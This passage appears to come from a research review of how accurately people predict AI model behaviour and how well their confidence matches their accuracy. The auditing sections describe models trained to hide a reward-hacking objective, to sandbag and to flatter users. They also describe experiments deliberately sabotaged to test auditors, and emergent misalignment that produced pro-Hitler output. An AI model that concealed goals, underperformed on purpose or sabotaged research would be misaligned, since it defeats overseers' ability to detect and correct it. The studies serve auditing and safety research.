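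People with strong views about AI's future weren't noticeably more accurate either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. AI Digest respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

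A record of good AI forecasts may be a better guide. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421 AI Digest respondents, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. These are only two people, and Epoch AI may have mentioned them because they did well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the most successful AI forecasters built their reputations largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believing the result even when it sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he was close to right about the size of the largest training run of 2024. Most of his predictions about politics and culture failed. Readers remember the essay partly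 because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works for other people. If Nardo is right about the method, even the best forecasters may know little about why a particular model behaves as it does, despite knowing the trend well.

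## Researchers' predictions of model behaviour and of experiment results

Predictions about particular models and methods are quicker to test than forecasts of AI progress. It takes hours or weeks to find out which of two training methods works better or what a given model will do with a new request. Several research groups have tested such predictions since 2024, but most did not record how sure people were of their answers. Their results can therefore show limited knowledge, but not a gap between confidence and accuracy.

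### Which of two ideas will work better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers to predict which of two competing methods would do better on a set of benchmarks. The methods might be, for example, two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Both came from the same published paper, because results in different papers can differ for irrelevant reasons, such as how the data was prepared. The right answer was the method that won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

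The human test used 45 pairs from five topics in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each topic had its own five researchers, 25 in all. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and on average they had written 19 papers. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, picking one method and explaining why. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, about what coin tosses would give.

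Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a search tool for earlier papers. The resulting system got 29 pairs right, or 64.4 percent. Without the training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing.

With only 45 pairs, the researchers' true success rate could be from about 35 to 63 percent, so they may have had some skill. The pairs were also harder than average, at least for the AI system, which was right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. The result doesn't show that AI researchers can never tell a good idea from a bad one, because most of the really bad ideas presumably never make it into a paper, even as a baseline.

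Wen and colleagues also report 60 percent accuracy for the best researcher on each topic. This figure is inflated, because the best researchers were identified by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, each would get 4.5 right on average, but the top scorer would average 6.2, or 69 percent. The top score would be a bit lower if their guesses overlapped, but 60 percent is no evidence of skill. A fair test would pick the best researchers on one set of pairs and score them on another.

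The researchers agreed with the majority on their topic 75.1 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if groups of five had tossed coins. So they shared some opinions about which methods work, but those opinions didn't help them predict the results for these pairs. One may be a preference for sophisticated mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that, in pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, its complexity had often misled the researchers.

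The study didn't measure how confident the researchers were, so a guess counts the same in the results as an answer given with certainty. The results therefore show that the researchers' knowledge was limited, but not whether they overrated it. Asking for a probability with each answer would have taken a few seconds and made it possible to check.

### Experiments that nobody had run yet

Published papers are an unrepresentative sample of experiments. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, avoided this problem by collecting predictions before the experiments took place. For each of six new projects at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, three or four researchers predicted the answers to the main questions in writing, including the person about to run the experiment. These were questions that safety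 researchers work on every day, such as whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour.

Weighted by question importance, 39.8 percent of the predictions were right, 27.6 percent were partly right and 32.6 percent were wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, getting between 34 and 47 percent fully right. It's hard to say how much better this is than guessing, because the questions didn't have a fixed number of possible answers.

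The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so the researchers' low scores can't be explained by someone selecting surprising results. But researchers rarely spend two weeks on an experiment if they already know how it will come out, so any set of real research questions leaves out the things they can predict easily. A low score on such a set is weak evidence of how much they know overall. The main results are accuracy scores with no stated probabilities, so they can't show whether the researchers expected to do better.

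Some of the error in such predictions is also unavoidable. For *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at designing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reran 24 machine learning experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. From the variation in the results, they estimate that even a perfect predictor would have about a third of the error of someone who expects each experiment to repeat the previous score. They also had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models closed about half of the gap between that simple rule's error and the perfect predictor's. They didn't give the same test to people, although they had 24 experts available.

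### What TasteVal found about experts

Each expert in TasteVal worked on a research problem, such as choosing the best training data from a large pool of web pages, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. They described the experiments they wanted, and an AI coding agent ran them and reported the results. They could then use the results to decide what to try next. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

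At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt at each became the standard for comparison. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard by a factor of 2.3, meaning roughly that it needed 43 percent of the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed so much between problems. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, choosing the best person after the fact favours the humans, because the average expert must have done worse. The figure for Opus 5.5 is an average over several attempts.

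The comparison is a limited measure of understanding. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many of them presumably do at work, and the problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the problems without telling them the scoring method, and compared them with the original results of the experts, who had known it. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few problems, these drops could be due to chance.

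The best experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold. The experts' check for noise shows they knew they could be wrong. This is good evidence against the idea that AI experts are generally overconfident about their results, though it comes only from the strongest attempts, and Jaffe and Sherburn report no self-ratings of the experts' performance.

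TasteVal also makes the poor predictions in the earlier studies look less serious. A researcher who can't predict which of two methods will work better may still find out quickly by trying both. Trial and error works less well when an experiment costs millions of dollars, or when researchers need to predict rare behaviour in a model that people already use.

### A result that researchers didn't expect

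In early 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues published the paper "Emergent Misalignment". They had used examples to train an existing language model to write code with security holes and not warn the user. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it praised Hitler and made statements hostile to humanity. The team discovered this by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

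Before publishing, the team tested whether others would have predicted its results by giving AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asking how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the researchers didn't know which were real. In the team's summary, which Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes, respondents found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

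Mixing real results with invented ones was a good idea, because researchers who saw only the real result could have guessed that it was true, since people are rarely surveyed about experiments that found nothing. But a surprise rating is only a rough substitute for a probability. One person may call a result highly surprising if she gives it a 15 percent chance, and another only if he gives it less than 1 percent. The first would be well calibrated if about one in seven such results turned out to be true. Because the survey collected surprise ratings instead of probabilities, it can't distinguish sensible doubt from overprecision.

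The result had also surprised the team, so this was the kind of question that even well-calibrated experts get wrong. The survey shows that safety researchers can be wrong about the effect of a simple change in training, but not how often they are.

After the paper came out, some people on Twitter said they had expected the results all along. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. It also quotes Evans's reply to one of them, that researchers who didn't know the results had not expected them. The people on Twitter weren't the ones surveyed, so some of them may really have expected the results. But predictions should be recorded before the results are known, because anyone who rates her understanding of AI models after reading the explanation is likely to give herself credit for predictions she never made.

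Researchers soon produced the same effect in other ways. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a team at Imperial College London produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, and that these data caused it more often than insecure code did. By then a well-informed researcher could probably have predicted that some other kind of harmful training data would also cause it.

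Explaining the effect has been harder. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight kinds of bad behaviour in models trained on different data, reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. They have proposed several explanations that make different predictions, but have tested them on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can tell which is right. The kind of bad behaviour also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. A researcher who says "I understand emergent misalignment" may mean that she can reproduce it, which is easy to justify, or that she can predict which data will cause which behaviour, which is harder to justify.

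### Evaluators looking for something hidden

Evaluators often have to check a model for problems without knowing what to look for. An auditing game tests whether they can do this by giving them a model with a planted trait. In the best-known example, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective connected with reward hacking and not to reveal it. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing what the people who set the scoring wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

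Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The game involved a single planted objective, and the teams can't replay it because they now know the answer. Evaluators had less success in a later game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that teams couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models just by sending them requests and reading the replies. As reported, both results cover whether teams found the trait but not how sure they were, so we can't tell whether the successful teams knew they were right or whether the unsuccessful ones thought they had succeeded.

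To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when its only tool was ordinary conversation, and 58 percent of the time with the most useful extra tool.

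The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The researchers taught some models the behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations, and they used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Several tools that helped the agent with the easy models made no difference or made it do worse with the hard ones.

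This matters for human evaluators too, although none took part. Someone who has practised on easy models will have good reason to feel competent, but her success may not carry over to a model whose faults arose in another way. This is a bit like the finance quiz, where familiarity with debt seemed to encourage people to choose an answer to a question they couldn't solve. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on only one kind of model risks "building false confidence" in those tools. Nobody knows which kind is most like the models that companies will release next.

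### Auditors who did state their confidence

Shenoy and colleagues measured both the confidence and the accuracy of 25 people who audited research projects rather than models. A researcher had carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and had also produced 12 versions with deliberate flaws that led to a false conclusion. The auditors, whose experience with machine learning and AI safety varied, did 104 audits in total. They had 90 minutes per project, could use AI assistants and rerun the code, and knew that each project had an even chance of being flawed. At the end of each audit, they stated the probability that the project was flawed.

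The auditors' median probability was 54 percent for flawed projects and 40 percent for honest ones. If you picked one audit of each kind at random, the flawed project would have the higher probability 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 77 percent, so the auditors may have been unable to tell the two kinds apart. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 percent of the cases where they had a chance to.

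The detection rates that Shenoy and colleagues report at two cut-offs are enough to work out a rough calibration table:

| Auditor's stated probability of a deliberate flaw | Audits | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 23 | 10 | 43% |
| 30% to 53% | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| 54% or more | 43 | 28 | 65% |

In the middle row, the auditors' estimates were about right. In the top row, the auditors thought the project was probably honest, and they were wrong 10 times out of 23. Well-calibrated auditors would have expected to be wrong fewer than seven times. If they had all put the chance of a flaw at 29 percent, ten or more errors would occur by chance about one time in ten, and less often if they had said 5 or 10 percent. This suggests overprecision among auditors who believed nothing was wrong, but the evidence is weak because several auditors looked at each project and could all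 miss the same flaw.

The bottom row is harder to judge without knowing how far above 54 percent the auditors' estimates were. An average estimate of 65 percent would mean they were well calibrated, while 90 percent would mean they were far too sure. Overall, the auditors seem to have mostly recognised that they couldn't tell the difference. Many sensibly stayed fairly close to their starting estimate of 50 percent.

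Shenoy and colleagues note that when auditors did suggest the right correction, they often gave it a low probability and listed wrong ones next to it. This is closer to underconfidence, or at least suggests that they couldn't tell their good ideas from their bad ones. The strongest AI models did somewhat better than the people, even though the models couldn't rerun anything, but the difference could be due to chance.

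The auditors learned the truth after each audit, so those who did several had some chance to adjust. Evaluators of real models rarely get such feedback. If they conclude that a model is safe and nothing bad happens, they may have been right, or a fault may not have appeared yet.

### What ordinary users expect of a model

Much of the early research on predicting model behaviour used members of the public. The largest study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), collected 18,972 judgments from people recruited on Prolific, a paid-survey website. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy.

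Participants first saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds and used more of those. Wrong answers tended to change people's estimates more than right ones.

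People seemed to reason about the model as they would about a person. Someone who can solve an economics problem can normally do simple arithmetic, but Llama 2, one of the models in the study, solved the economics problem and failed the arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a football match correctly, then got a nearly identical question wrong. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) reports that participants did the same task quite well when the answers came from another person, and much worse when they came from a language model.

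Vafa and colleagues recorded confidence in the form of probabilities, so in principle the study could measure overprecision. But they didn't score people's answers directly. They used them to build a statistical model of what people would believe about any pair of questions, and compared its estimates with the performance of eight language models. The score for each question was

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

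where y is 1 if the language model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimated belief that it would be right, and α says how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 had the best score when right and wrong answers counted equally, at 0.569, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50 percent. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence.

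The ranking at high stakes rests on small differences. GPT-4 and Alpaca were only one or two percentage points apart, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people gave the model, on average, a little over a 60 percent chance of getting those questions right, and they did so for all eight models. There is stronger evidence that, after seeing one answer, people had little idea which questions any of the models would fail.

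The formula also rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. When α is 1, someone who believes that a model has a 70 percent chance of being right can expect a score of 0.58 if she reports 70 percent, and 0.70 if she reports 100 percent. Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that doesn't have this fault and got similar results.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest for the models involved, and they never applied directly to AI developers. The participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model after seeing one answer, while developers see thousands of answers from a model they know well. Rambachan suggested at the time that people might improve with experience. One way to check is Carlini's (2023) online game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, in which players estimate the probability that GPT-4 will answer a given question correctly, then see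 whether it did. Carlini wrote that many people "speak very confidently" about what language models can do, but he suspected most of them didn't know. A version that tested developers on their own company's current model would be easy to make and would measure their calibration directly.

### Predicting a chatbot's personality

A more recent study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 American adults, also from Prolific, to write instructions in ordinary English describing the personality of a chatbot for emotional support. Before talking to it, they predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty, humour and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

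On average, people's predictions were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than they were when measured, and less sycophantic and much less serious. They seem to have been optimistic about their own creations, which would be worrying in developers too.

But for all 15 traits, participants who predicted a higher level tended to get one, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68. Their predictions were fairly accurate about the order of the chatbots on each trait but inaccurate about the level. Accuracy about the level depends on how the researchers put predictions and measurements on one scale. A participant who gave her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy probably meant that it would be very kind. On the researchers' scale, the maximum was the highest value they could get with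 instructions written to make the model as empathetic as possible. Converting a 1-to-7 rating of financial knowledge into a quiz score poses the same difficulty. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaling may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

Another weakness of the answer key is that the researchers based it on the internal activity of a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, rather than on what the chatbots said to participants. They measured this activity just after the model had read the instructions and calculated from it how strongly each trait should appear. When they tested the method on instructions written to express a trait at five levels, it worked well for empathy and formality but poorly for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Some participants may therefore have been marked wrong even though they correctly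 predicted how their chatbots would talk.

The study measured confidence by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they could predict unintended behaviour, both before and after using the chatbot. About half also saw a chart of the predicted traits, which made them trust the chatbot more but did not make them more confident in their predictions. Karny and colleagues compared the two groups' average confidence but did not compare each participant's confidence with their accuracy, so it is unknown whether the confident participants predicted better than the others.

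## Studies that took a self-rating and a test from the same people

Financial surveys can measure a confidence gap because the same people rate their knowledge and take a quiz. In a few similar experiments with AI, participants rated how well they understood a model, or how well they did with its help, and researchers compared the ratings with their actual understanding or performance. Most participants were students or members of the public. The professionals were data scientists, who worked with models far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT.

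### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to most people's belief that they know how something like a zip works, which lasts until someone asks them to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

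Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four suggested reasons why people overrate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work. They can't tell when an explanation is complete, although they can tell whether they have named a country's capital. They also rarely have to explain anything complicated. At least two of these reasons could apply to AI developers, because they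 can name every component of a language model but have no agreed standard for when someone has fully explained why it refused a request. The last reason applies to them less, since many of them write papers and give talks.

Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual assumption that ratings fall because explaining a zip reveals gaps in people's knowledge of zips. Explaining may make people more modest in general, or make them use the scale more strictly. In either case, the size of the fall doesn't measure how wrong the first rating was. Researchers need a test to find out which of the two self-ratings was closer to the truth.

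### Lay users and a model of loan risk

Chromik and colleagues added a test when they looked for the illusion in people using an AI model. Participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, meaning that it combined the votes of many simple decision trees. It used seven facts about the borrower, such as the number of dependents. The website explained each prediction with Shapley values, a method from game theory that splits a prediction into contributions:

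predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions of the borrower's facts

The average risk was 32 percent. One borrower had three or more dependents, which lowered the prediction by 7 points. If other facts about the borrower had raised it by a total of 10 points, the predicted risk would have been 35 percent. The average and the contributions add up exactly to each borrower's prediction, but the effect of each fact depends on the others, so having three or more dependents can change another borrower's prediction by a different amount. A person who fully understands sixteen of these explanations may therefore still be unable to predict the seventeenth.

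One group of 40 people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part under supervision by video call. Another 107, all with at least an undergraduate degree, did the study online on their own. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding on a scale where 1 meant knowing which facts the model used, 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, and 7 meant knowing the effect of every value and how the facts interact. These were the average ratings:

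| Stage just completed | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants had to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two, they had to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone guessing at random would average about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

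Writing an explanation clearly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group. Those participants spent longer on it (11 minutes against 7) and may have found more gaps in their understanding, but a researcher was also watching them, which could have made them more modest. Taking the test didn't lower the ratings in either group. Most people got about five of the eight questions wrong and apparently didn't notice. The online group's ratings fell by a full point only after they saw their results, ending below the ratings they gave before seeing any explanations.

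The test was strict, though, because it counted a prediction in the neighbouring range as wrong. Predictions missed by only a little over one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so participants had learned something about the model, but not enough to pick the right fifth of the scale. There is also no agreed way to convert a rating of 4.6 into an expected number of right answers. The clearest result is that the explanations raised people's ratings, which then fell by more than that increase after people saw their test results.

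### Students who had to predict the model

Chromik and colleagues tested all their participants after showing them the explanations, so we can't tell from their scores how much the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal (2020) measured that directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the output of either a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

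In one version of the test, students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added and made the same predictions again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the other version, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output if some of the words or facts in the input were changed.

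Hase and Bansal took two precautions to make the test harder to pass without understanding the model. They never tested students on the examples that had been explained, because many explanations reveal the answer. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise a student could score well by judging the review herself and assuming the model agreed.

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63 percent of the outputs for reviews and 71 percent for incomes, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then saw one of five kinds of explanation and rated it from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

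| Explanation | What it shows | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change in accuracy | Incomes: rating | Incomes: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How much each of five words or facts counted | 4.8 | +1.0 | 5.4 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | 3.9 | +1.7 | 5.0 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar example the model has learned | 4.5 | +3.7 | 4.2 | +1.7 |
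| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the output | 3.9 | −1.9 | 4.6 | +5.3 |
| Composite | All four together | 4.5 | +3.8 | 5.1 | +0.3 |

The margins of error are about 9 to 13 points either way, so LIME on incomes is the only clear improvement in the table. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes also helped with changed inputs, by 9.5 points. They made 20 such comparisons in all, and about one would have looked significant by chance even if no explanation had helped.

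Students liked the composite explanations, but these added almost nothing to their accuracy on incomes. LIME got the highest ratings for both models but helped with only one of them. For individual answers, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and about the same for incomes. That range is consistent with no relation, but also with a useful one, since 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points across the whole scale. Hase and Bansal's results therefore don't settle whether the ratings tracked usefulness. The students were also rating the explanations rather than themselves, although someone who thinks an explanation shows why a model did something probably also thinks they now know why.

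One item shows how an explanation can seem clear but be useless. The model had classified a review as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The students had to predict how the model would classify a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. The rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the new version. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students had seen explanations.

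Later researchers have automated this kind of test. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a program takes the student's place and uses the explanations to predict a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The test questions differ systematically from the explained ones, so the program can't succeed just by finding a similar example. Automation makes it easier to compare explanation methods, but a program's score doesn't measure whether people overrate what they have learned.

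### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) measured both self-rated and tested understanding among people who build models professionally. The study covered two interpretability tools, programs that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. One tool produces Shapley values for an existing model. The other trains a generalised additive model, which is easier to chart because it adds up a separate effect for each input.

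In the first study, 11 data scientists and machine learning researchers at a large technology company used one of the tools to examine a model that predicted income from census data. Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, so the chart showed a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Four participants noticed something odd about it. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." One ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, found that the result agreed with the chart, and rated their confidence 7 out of 7.

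The data had four such faults, so the 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one. They did so 11 times, counting even passing remarks of confusion. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. These two numbers don't quite show a gap between confidence and understanding, because someone can read a chart correctly without asking whether the data behind it are any good, though checking the data is a large part of what the tools are for.

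The second study was a survey of 197 people. Half saw the real charts, and the other half saw charts on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared most important. Anyone who compared the altered charts with what they knew about incomes could have seen that something was wrong.

As far as a survey of this size could tell, people who saw the scrambled charts were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real ones. The two groups also rated the model about equally ready for use. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. One participant with four years of experience in machine learning looked at the scrambled charts and saw no "red flags". But people who saw the scrambled charts were clearly less confident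 that the model itself was reasonable, so some of them had noticed that something was wrong without blaming the explanation.

The self-ratings tracked a simpler skill much more closely. Respondents answered four multiple-choice questions by reading facts off the charts, such as which input ranked third. Their confidence that they understood the charts correlated with their score at 0.49, compared with about 0.10 between self-rating and quiz score in the Spanish financial survey. With only four questions, luck must have lowered the correlation, so the true correlation is probably higher.

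Two features of the survey may have raised the correlation. The additive model's charts were easier, and the people who saw them scored higher and felt more confident, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between the tools rather than people's insight into their own skill. The respondents were also a mixed group. Kaur and colleagues advertised partly on social media, offered a $20 gift card, and had to discard 56 of 253 responses for gibberish or copied text. If some people who knew little about machine learning, and knew that they knew little, remained in the sample, they would have strengthened the correlation and made the profession look worse than it is on the survey's other measures.

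Reading a value off a chart also takes much less knowledge than explaining what the value means. When respondents were asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, 5.6 percent described it accurately and 16.4 percent described it partly accurately. Another 23.4 percent only repeated the axis label, and 54.6 percent were wrong, often because they mistook the score for the prediction itself. The four questions could not measure this understanding, because a person can find the third-longest bar without knowing what the bars measure.

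More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately. They were also slightly less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable (correlations with experience of −0.17 and −0.27) and less willing to deploy the model. If training mainly made people overconfident, one would expect the more experienced respondents in this group to be more confident.

### People working with ChatGPT

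In a newer group of experiments, people judge how well they did with a language model's help. The best known, from Aalto University in Finland, is *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In it, 246 Americans recruited through Prolific attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the same problems Jansen and colleagues had used to study the Dunning-Kruger effect. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. They rated their confidence after every answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

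They averaged 13.0 correct answers and estimated 16.5. Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, had overestimated their scores on the same problems by only about 1.4. It would be natural to conclude that AI more than doubles the error, but a second study by Fernandes and colleagues contradicts this. They recruited 500 more people, gave AI to half of them, and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate. These are the averages for the 452 people left after exclusions, mostly of those who had finished too fast:

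| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly the same amount, so the large error in the first study probably had more to do with the participants or the setting than with AI. People with ChatGPT had less room to overestimate because their true scores were higher, but a statistical model that allows for this also found no clear difference in bias between the groups. Only the group without ChatGPT showed the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

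Much of the error came from overestimating ChatGPT. After the first study, participants thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. About 59 percent said they had relied on it heavily, often pasting in the problem and accepting the reply, so when they rated their own performance, they were mostly rating ChatGPT's. Someone who knew that this model solved about two-thirds of such problems could have corrected most of the error without any insight into their own reasoning.

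The confidence ratings show how well users could tell ChatGPT's good answers from its bad ones. In the first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 when the final answer was right and 77 when it was wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. In the second study the figure was 62 percent with AI and 61 percent without, so people were no better at spotting wrong answers with ChatGPT, even though it improved their answers.

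In the second study, people with ChatGPT were on average about 85 percent confident and 67 percent right, a gap of 18 points. People without it were about 75 percent confident and 49 percent right, a gap of 27 points. These gaps are only approximate, because the confidence slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", and someone who had narrowed a problem down to two options might reasonably have put it near the bottom. Still, the smaller gap among people with ChatGPT is another reason to doubt that AI made people more overconfident.

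In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which used a different task, people underestimated themselves. The study had 704 participants in five groups, one of them without AI, who predicted their score on a final test with a maximum of six. Every group guessed too low on average, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. This may be because the test was easy. About 43 percent of participants got everything right or everything wrong. Since people underestimated themselves, most of these participants probably got everything right, so they couldn't have guessed too high. The law school problems were hard, at least without help, so the two results together look a lot like the hard-easy effect.

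### Does AI literacy help?

AI literacy, like numeracy, can be tested or self-rated. Fernandes and colleagues used a self-report scale with 31 items, which covers technical understanding, the ability to judge AI critically, and practical use. These are its correlations with the results of people who used ChatGPT, with the first study's figure before the second's:

| Self-rated ability | Correlation with overestimation | Correlation with actual score |
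|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21, 0.20 | −0.06, −0.04 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Practical application | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.12 |

None of the correlations between self-rated AI literacy and actual score is statistically significant, so people who rated themselves highly did no better on the problems. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores somewhat more. The average overestimate was 3.5 questions, and it was about 0.8 of a question higher for each additional standard deviation of self-rated technical understanding.

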